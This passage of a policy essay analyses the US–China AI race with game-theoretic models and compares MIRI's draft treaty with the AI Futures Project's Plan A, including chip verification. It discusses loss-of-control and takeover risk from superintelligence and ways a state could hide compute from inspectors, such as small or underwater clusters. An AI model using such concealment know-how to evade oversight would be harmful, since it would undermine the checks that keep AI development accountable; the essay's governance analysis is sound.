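| 0.5 / 0.8 | Race 0.50, halt 0.80 | Race 0.13, halt 0.15 | Halt either way |

The 0.52 is the 0.8 probability that both sides avoid catastrophe multiplied by 0.65, the average of a racer's two equally likely payoffs, 1 and 0.3. A country that halts while its rival races alone has a 0.9 chance of getting 0.3, the value of a rival's win, so its expected payoff is 0.27.

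When the risks are 0.1 and 0.2, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and each gets a payoff of 0.52, although each would have got 0.8 if both had halted. A promise to halt isn't worth much here, because each side gains by breaking it.

When the risks are 0.5 and 0.6, each country prefers to halt if its rival halts and to race if its rival races, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should halt if it sees more than about a 27 per cent chance that its rival will halt too. An agreement can therefore succeed without changing what either side wants, as long as it gives both enough assurance that the other will halt.

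When a second racer raises the risk from 0.5 to 0.8, a country does better by halting even if it has no assurance that its rival will halt too. Tegmark's proposal fits this case, and so would a unilateral pause. The country's values are the same in all three rows, so the kind of game it is playing depends only on the estimate of risk.

### How much risk makes a halt worthwhile?

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to stay ahead, thinks any arms-control deal would be extremely unstable because both sides would be tempted to break out of it. Hunter Ash, another advocate of building, argues that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can have them without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. He concludes that a country could safely hold back from building one only if the chance of catastrophe were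 well above 50 per cent.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, replies that the threshold also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The essay assigns a value of zero to a world where neither side builds superintelligence. If winning is a gain of *W* and catastrophe is a loss of *D*, a country whose rival holds back should also hold back if the risk of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 50 per cent only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. It drops to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

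Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the research organisation RAND, reached a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose a country that keeps to the baseline would still beat a faster rival a quarter of the time. The two then face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from haste is less than a quarter of the advantage of coming first. If the harm is greater, both can keep to the baseline as long as each trusts the other to do so. In a later RAND model, described in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

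Abraham and colleagues extended their model to many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. If the gains from coming first outweigh the risk, cooperation is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, because the steady profits from ordinary AI have less time to add up. People who expect AGI soon have the most urgent reason to want an agreement, but in this model an agreement is also harder to sustain if they are right.

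The models differ more on what a country should do when its rival is already racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which rivals race even though their expected losses from catastrophe exceed their expected gains. A worse catastrophe widens this region because it raises the value AGI must have to justify the risk, without changing the value at which rivals start racing to build it first.

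In Abraham and colleagues' model, too, one accelerating country is enough to expose both to the full shared harm, so the other may as well accelerate. The same is true in the illustration above if a second racer adds no danger. Halting while a rival races is better only if a second racer would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than half, for instance from 50 per cent to below 23 per cent. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a reason for a country to halt alone only if its own entry into the race would make catastrophe much more likely.

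In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when a country should race or pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute. In the model, a country that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of losing control. If the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, pausing alongside a rival is worthwhile when catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing while the rival races is worthwhile only when catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. As one country pulls ahead, this threshold falls for the leader and rises for the country behind. The leader may therefore pause while the other country races to catch up, which they call "Subversion". A country that pauses in their model does not halt completely and can still reach superintelligence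 safely.

### Where the argument is weakest

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 per cent on surveys of researchers. The median respondent often put the chance of human extinction at around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that severe. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, while Demis Hassabis has said only that the risk is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. In the illustration, a country whose rival halts should also halt if its own risk is above 20 per cent, so someone who accepts every step of the argument but puts the risk at 10 per cent would still race.

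That 20 per cent threshold comes from valuing a halt at 0.8. If a halt were worth 0.95, the threshold would be 5 per cent, and if it were worth 0.6, the threshold would be 40 per cent. People who expect superintelligence to cure diseases soon will value a halt less, because it would delay those cures. One reader of the philosophy teacher's essay pointed out that a leader who got superintelligence quickly could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The teacher doubted that government leaders think this way, but conceded that the heads of AI companies might.

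The value a country puts on a Chinese victory also matters, but only if China races, because China cannot win if it halts. If the illustration treats a Chinese victory as no better than a catastrophe, racing is always the best response to China racing, even when the risks are 0.5 and 0.8. If a Chinese victory is worth 0.7 instead of 0.3 and the risks are 0.5 and 0.6, halting is narrowly the best choice whether China races or halts. A government that dreads a Chinese victory can still prefer a mutual halt, but it will want much stronger assurance that China has stopped.

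A reader of Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was about whether permanent authoritarian rule is a greater danger than losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator.

A careful leader might also face less risk than a careless one. Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead gives a country time to spend on safety when the danger is greatest. Likewise, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who knows it is far ahead takes more precautions. In the illustration, a country that could cut its own risk from 0.5 to 0.1 would do better to race than to join a halt. *AI 2027* seems to treat such a reduction as possible in its "slowdown" ending.

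Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use a lead this way. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment, and they object that Aschenbrenner's plan would fail if China attacked before the United States finished or refused its terms afterwards. The lead may also be too short for the safety work. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the leading company's competitors only three to nine months behind. Every month spent on safety shortens that lead, and if the work takes longer than the lead lasts, the leading country must either rush the work or let its rival overtake it.

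## What agreements with China do they propose?

MIRI and the AI Futures Project have each published a detailed plan. Both begin with a deal between the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies and enough influence to bring in other countries. MIRI would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while the AI Futures Project would let it continue slowly and in public, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan, also commented on earlier versions of MIRI's.

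MIRI's plan is a draft agreement in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, call its numbers best guesses that would need further study. They sketch a gradual path to the agreement because they don't expect governments to adopt it all at once. The two countries would start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come later, once the two sides had tested ways to check compliance.

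### Limits on training

Training a new AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, run on thousands of specialised chips. MIRI's draft agreement limits that number. MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until after training, when it may be too late. A developer can estimate the number of operations before starting, and an inspector can check it, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

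| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve on site; only methods on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The prohibition starts at 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well below the level of the best AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. People could still use existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed the limit by mid-2025. Many of those are free to download, so no government could take them back, but a separate limit on further training would stop anyone from changing them much. Officials could allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP for uses such as self-driving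 cars and medicine.

MIRI admits it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement takes effect, and that secret research afterwards won't make 10²² FLOP enough. It would rather set the limits too low than too high, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

### The largest cluster outside the register

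Limits on training would achieve little if people could gather chips in secret. The draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and bring it into a registered site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI says a well-funded university laboratory has roughly that many. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely for permitted work.

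Countries would update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and destroy broken ones only under supervision. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

A simple calculation shows why Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Suppose a developer uses 8-bit numbers and gets half of the theoretical speed in practice. Each chip then performs about 990 trillion useful operations a second, and 16 chips perform 1.584 × 10¹⁶. The time they need to reach the prohibited level is

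10²⁴ ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 730 days.

The largest unregistered cluster would therefore need two years to reach the limit, or four years if it used 16-bit numbers and ran at the same share of its theoretical speed. It would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in under three hours.

Two years is a long time to run a secret project, but it is possible. Ten such clusters working together without any loss of speed would need only 73 days. The draft tries to prevent this by counting networked chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and by restricting research into training on scattered computers. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 or 10,000 chips to be easy to find, but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

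The limit also looks very strict compared with the largest training runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same 16 chips about 200 years, so governments could allow much bigger clusters and still prevent people from repeating such a run on unregistered chips. Bigger clusters would also be easier to find. MIRI answers that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a much more capable model in the future than it does today.

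### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to match earlier models might fall much faster, by a factor of 60 a year. The same hundredfold drop would then take less than 14 months.

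A single discovery might come without the warning that steady progress would give. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A reader of MIRI's explanation thought superintelligence might be possible with just 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100. Enforcing a limit that low would be very impractical, so the reader thought governments needed a plan that didn't depend on it.

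If the reader is right about 10²⁰ FLOP, MIRI's training limits cannot prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues respond mainly by proposing to restrict the research that produces better algorithms. Inspectors would check that runs above the reporting threshold used only approved methods. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately tighten the limits for up to thirty days. They also want governments to act soon, while training still takes many chips.

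Another weakness of the draft, its lighter attention to how people use existing models, has grown since its publication. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. That reasoning became harder to accept in November 2026, when METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people ran it, which would require more invasive inspections. Negotiators starting from this draft would probably have to add such controls.

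### The ban on research

The draft would restrict four kinds of research: much better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to evade the limits or train it outside monitored sites, better methods of making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Officials would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

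Each country would set up or empower an agency to warn researchers about the rules and punish those who broke them. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. In 1994, several countries set up a centre to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, partly so they wouldn't sell their skills abroad.

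One objection is that this would restrict scientific inquiry far more than an ordinary arms treaty does. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that if governments limited only chips, better algorithms would eventually make home computers dangerous, and governments would then have to monitor those computers or give up.

They also point to precedents. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when a private citizen produces it. A 1951 law lets the government stop inventors from publishing or using their inventions. Biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed not to carry out certain dangerous DNA experiments.

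These examples show that governments and scientists can restrict research, but nuclear weapons research was a small field largely under state control. Many universities teach AI methods, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people know the technical basics. American courts have also never settled whether automatically classifying nuclear weapons information violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

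MIRI has already narrowed its proposed research ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, restricts any improvement in the efficiency of the most advanced AI and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft covers only work that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed. That allows more research, but officials would have to decide what counts as significant, often before anyone knows the result.

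Critics also worry that a government could turn its power to track researchers and monitor computers against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave an aligned superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This reply should appeal to people who think the builders of a superintelligence could control it. MIRI doubts they could, so it is comparing its plan with an outcome it considers unlikely.

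### Who would be in charge?

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the limits, maintain the list of approved methods and coordinate inspections. The council would appoint the technical body's director for four years, and either country could veto its decisions. Both would also check compliance through their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned.

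The book's draft treaty uses the same training limits but divides power differently. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and other countries would be elected to the remaining ten. Most decisions would need only a majority, so the other members could outvote both the United States and China.

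The November draft is more realistic about what two rival powers might accept. Other countries could join, but they couldn't vote on the rules unless the two founders let them into the council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, poses a problem because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

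The draft provides for short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but the council must approve each one by consensus. As founders, China and the United States could apparently each block an inspection on their own territory. The other power would still have its spies and satellites, and the refusal would itself look suspicious. Under the book's draft, a majority of the council could order the inspection despite the objection.

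### Violations, withdrawal and the risk of war

A country that suspects a violation would first ask for an explanation. The other country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. If the council then found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions.

If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence, the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions", such as cyber sabotage, seizing chips or military strikes on data centres. These could target countries outside the agreement as well as members. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. A country that used force would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory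 or overthrow a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain a possible target afterwards. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. They left these out to keep the draft's deterrents to a minimum.

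Critics can reasonably object that a plan to enforce a treaty with air strikes could start a war. Scher and colleagues answer that governments would use force against dangerous AI development with or without a treaty. They think clear rules make the threat of force more credible, so that force is less likely to be needed, and also limit what an attacker may do. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

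Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence about an attack on a data centre in China or the United States. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, and the most likely target may be a country that never joined. The draft invokes the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it permits striking first.

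A race could also lead to war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country would have good reason to attack if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody has shown whether war is more likely with an agreement on these terms or without one. That probably depends on how many powerful countries don't join.

### Could it work without every country?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The United States and China would therefore need a way to restrain countries that won't join the agreement.

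MIRI argues that a coalition can restrain non-members if it controls AI chips, the factories that make them and cloud access to them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all AI processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the specialized memory that AI chips use. China is trying to copy each of these steps, which is another reason to include it in the coalition. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone outside a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies to produce the most advanced AI hardware.

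Non-members would keep the chips they already owned, but those would wear out or become obsolete. They couldn't get around the limits by renting computing power from members, because inspectors would monitor how members' chips were used. Researchers from member countries would remain subject to the ban if they moved abroad, and could face arrest. Countries that joined would get supervised access to chips, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and import bans on their AI services.

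MIRI concedes that countries outside the agreement could still undermine it. Small countries might find the monitoring too expensive, and companies in member countries might lobby against rules that their foreign competitors didn't have to follow. A few leading researchers could greatly help a government that hadn't joined. Better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, though MIRI thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years. That estimate matters to the whole plan, but it is uncertain because nobody knows how quickly algorithms would improve without large experiments.

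Controlling the supply chain could keep outsiders from building a superintelligence, but the United States and China would still need a reason to cooperate. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to military alliances between rivals who faced a greater enemy. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, although Churchill was a fervent, lifelong anti-communist. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan.

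The comparison helps explain why governments might accept a large economic loss. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual output, and MIRI expects its plan to cost far less. MIRI also prefers this comparison to nuclear non-proliferation, which stops new countries from getting weapons but lets existing nuclear powers keep theirs. MIRI's plan would forbid everyone, including the two countries in charge, from building a superintelligence.

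Those allies could see the armies that threatened them, but no superintelligence exists yet and many officials doubt the danger. MIRI acknowledges that critics could say the threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. The threat also comes partly from the agreement's own members, since the United States and China are the countries most likely to build a superintelligence. A government that secretly broke the agreement might think it was about to win, whereas an ally who secretly helped Persia or Germany would have been helping an enemy.

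Wartime alliances often fall apart once the enemy is beaten, as when the Chinese civil war resumed after Japan's defeat. The halt MIRI proposes might have to last for decades without a visible enemy to hold its members together. If it worked well, some people might conclude that the danger had never been real.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo and colleagues present their plan as a story in which governments carry it out successfully, though imperfectly and only just in time. They recommend the plan but don't predict that governments will adopt it. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, plausibly and in detail, how they would succeed. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, and four features of the deal are meant to make the years in between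 safe.

The delay gives developers time to learn how to control each generation of AI before they build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and think none has anything close to an adequate plan for controlling it.

One proposed agreement would make all AI research public. Governments could then see what every company is doing and enforce limits on it. Outside scientists could check companies' safety claims, and a country that could read its rival's research would have less reason to fear a secret breakthrough.

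Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so that no company or country has a superintelligence to itself. Like Katzke and Futerman, Kokotajlo and colleagues fear that such a monopoly, even on aligned AI, could let a handful of people, or even one, take over the world. Letting others catch up reduces that danger, but it requires the United States to give up its lead and puts very capable AI in many more hands.

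The plan also puts the computing hardware where each side could destroy the other's, an arrangement they call "mutually assured compute destruction". The name recalls nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate. Here, a government that broke the deal and started to race could lose the chips it needed. The threat may be easier to believe than a nuclear one, because a data centre can be destroyed without destroying a city. Carrying out the threat would do more harm as economies came to rely on AI, and each side would need to be confident that it had found all of the other's chips.

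Making research public would also let anyone with hidden chips use the latest methods, a risk MIRI's plan tries to avoid. If those methods kept improving, a hidden project would need fewer and fewer chips, so Plan A relies even more than MIRI's draft on finding secret computing hardware. Under MIRI's ban, however, secret research is harder to detect because there is no public research to compare it with.

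### How the two plans differ

| | MIRI's agreement | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What may continue | Existing models, AI for specific uses and small training runs | Development of more capable AI, slowly and in public |
| How long limits last | No end date; possibly decades | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 |
| Who holds power | The United States and China, each with a veto | Governments enforce the limits; dozens of companies build the AI |
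| How it ends | When the council agrees that superintelligence can be built safely | Companies in several countries approach superintelligence together |

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt in MIRI's plan, though supporters of Plan A say the plan has no realistic way to end it. Before the halt ends, alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems that goes back years, and experts should agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments should also have strong controls against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project ready to resume development. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

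None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles, however. The agreement lasts indefinitely, and its members hold a review every three years. Both founders would have to agree to relax the limits permanently, so either could prolong the halt because it disagreed about the science or simply because a halt suited it. Defenders of MIRI's plan reply that officials decades from now will know much more about alignment than anyone does today, so fixing the terms in advance makes little sense. Supporters of Plan A respond that once the council began to approve more capable systems, the halt would come to resemble their own plan closely.

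Supporters of Plan A also doubt that a halt would last long enough. They say such agreements often collapsed in their war games, and that over thirty years a new government might withdraw or new rivals might appear. They would rather use the time to build somewhat more capable AI under tight control and have it help with alignment research. MIRI's limits would slow that research, because scientists could not train and study more advanced general-purpose systems.

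Scher and colleagues think that AI might be able to automate alignment research, but they call relying on this an "irresponsible gamble". Early systems might not be able to solve the hardest problems, and systems that could might already be too dangerous to trust. They accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but fear that it might be too short. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, they also want time to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

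The two groups disagree most about whether AI can become good enough to help with alignment while people can still control it. If it can, MIRI's plan would hold back the research most likely to end the halt. If it can't, Plan A would lead dozens of companies towards the same disaster more slowly, and its published research would help others follow them.

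## Could each side check that the other was complying?

Neither government would stop just because the other promised to. If the United States halted while China carried on in secret, it would give up its lead for nothing, and Beijing likewise fears that American companies would carry on. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. An agreement therefore needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply, and these must satisfy officials who expect cheating.

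Most proposals start with chips, because they are expensive, specialised and hard to make. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, find the ones already in use, and check what all of them were computing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals and examined how well the methods would work if dangerous training came to need fewer chips. They concluded that the search for existing chips would fail first.

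### New chips

Inspectors could start tracking new chips with existing methods. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make nearly all the processors for the world's AI chips. Inspectors there could record each chip and follow it through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre.

The INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, is a precedent. For thirteen years, each side could post inspectors at the gates of certain former missile plants, where they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them. A chip is much easier to carry out of a building than a missile, so inspectors for an AI treaty would probably have to work inside the factory and count the chips.

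This method misses every chip sold before the agreement began, and thieves could still divert a few in transit. A government might also build a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a factory for the most advanced chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, but that a simpler one would be easier to hide if less advanced chips were ever enough.

### Chips already in use

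According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only the largest sites, shows where just 15 per cent of the chips are.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre mainly by showing its cooling equipment. The table shows how that evidence disappears as a site gets smaller. It gives each site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. The last column gives the time a site would need to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the same speed per chip as in the earlier 16-chip calculation.

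| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130–150 MW | Very large buildings and power supply, often announced by the owner | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

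In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a data centre too small to spot by satellite could still break MIRI's limit within months.

Electricity records have much the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 chips. Inspectors would also need the local utility to cooperate, and a state could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

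A government that hid a data centre would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 chips could be put on the seabed. The sea would cool them, and satellites would probably not detect the heat. Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and common repairs in such clusters involve unplugging or cleaning a part by hand.

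Monitors would have their best chance of detecting a site at sea during construction, because only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues think a side that cheated would more likely use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. That isn't very reassuring, since workers and deliveries would attract much less attention there than at sea.

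Domestic authorities can also use tools such as reporting laws, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. These work well when a company is hiding chips from its government, but not when the government itself is hiding them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the records of firms that supply other data-centre equipment, and checking declared sites for hidden rooms.

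Under MIRI's draft, a country facing a short-notice inspection would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. Twenty inspections would be plenty to follow up good intelligence but far too few to search thousands of ordinary buildings.

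### What the chips are computing

Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted use from forbidden training. They could start with cameras and people on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

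Slower cables between groups of chips could also help. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas groups of chips that are only answering users' questions exchange very little. Slower cables would therefore make training inefficient while leaving ordinary use mostly unaffected. Scher warns that better methods for training on scattered computers could get around this limit.

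Inspectors could also make the operator declare what its chips had done, then rerun samples of the work elsewhere to see whether the results matched. If forbidden training made up 1 per cent of the work and inspectors reran 300 pieces at random, the chance that they would miss all of it would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The method works only if the records are complete and the operator can't alter them afterwards.

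*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes making such records with simple optical splitters, which would copy the signals in the fibre cables entering and leaving a cluster. Neither country would have to trust a chip that the other had made or tampered with. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device wouldn't help inspectors monitor a cluster they didn't know about.

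Chips that monitored and reported their own work would need fewer inspectors. According to the estimates Scher and colleagues use, versions secure against a capable state are two to five years away, though weaker ones could be ready in months. The AI Futures Project expects its own monitoring technology to take one or two years. Until such tools are ready, MIRI proposes keeping inspectors at the data centres and switching off any chips whose use they can't verify. If that meant switching off many chips, the agreement would quickly become unpopular.

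Military and intelligence agencies also have large computers that they won't want foreigners to examine. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This might persuade governments to sign, but it would weaken inspection where a state could most easily hide a project.

Checking that existing AI isn't doing forbidden research could be harder than spotting a new training run. Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult it would be, and think it might become impossible if AI advanced much further before an agreement began.

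### Small research teams

A large training run needs thousands of chips, but a few people with ordinary computers might find a better way to train AI. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the weak points in MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a secret project with many researchers and chips, but might miss a small team looking for an alternative to current methods.

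The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers in both countries, track where the leading ones work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If dozens of well-known scientists suddenly moved to a military institute, that would raise suspicion. Inspectors might also notice an unfamiliar method in the code for a permitted training run. A talented graduate student nobody was tracking would be much harder to find, and a researcher might not speak freely in an interview if an official from their own government was present.

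Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. The draft offers them asylum and confidential ways to report, bans retaliation against them and their families, and cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would keep them quiet. People working on a secret project might fear superintelligence and want to stop it. But they would have to trust a government already breaking the agreement to respect the part that protected them, so many would probably wait to report until they were safely abroad.

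Governments would also rely on their spies. Scher and Thiergart rate intelligence from human sources as highly feasible and ready within a year. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI makes technical surveillance cheaper and forgery easier, because they can help confirm what other evidence seems to show. MIRI's draft would forbid governments from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, as several nuclear treaties do.

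### The record of arms control

Inspection worked well under START I, the 1991 treaty that limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. The two sides exchanged missile test data and the locations of their weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Both countries had met the limits by the end of 2001. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production plants, and most of those members have since destroyed theirs under international verification.

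These successes mainly involved weapons and plants that governments had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but Iran hid enrichment work from it for years. The agency relied partly on satellite images and documents from other governments to investigate that work. In North Korea, detecting the problem didn't solve it. The agency demanded a special inspection after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium, but North Korea refused.

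The Soviet Union cheated on a larger scale. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades. The convention had no inspections, so this case isn't evidence that inspections fail. But the convention may be the closest parallel to a ban on AI research, because biologists can do forbidden work in laboratories that look much like legitimate ones.

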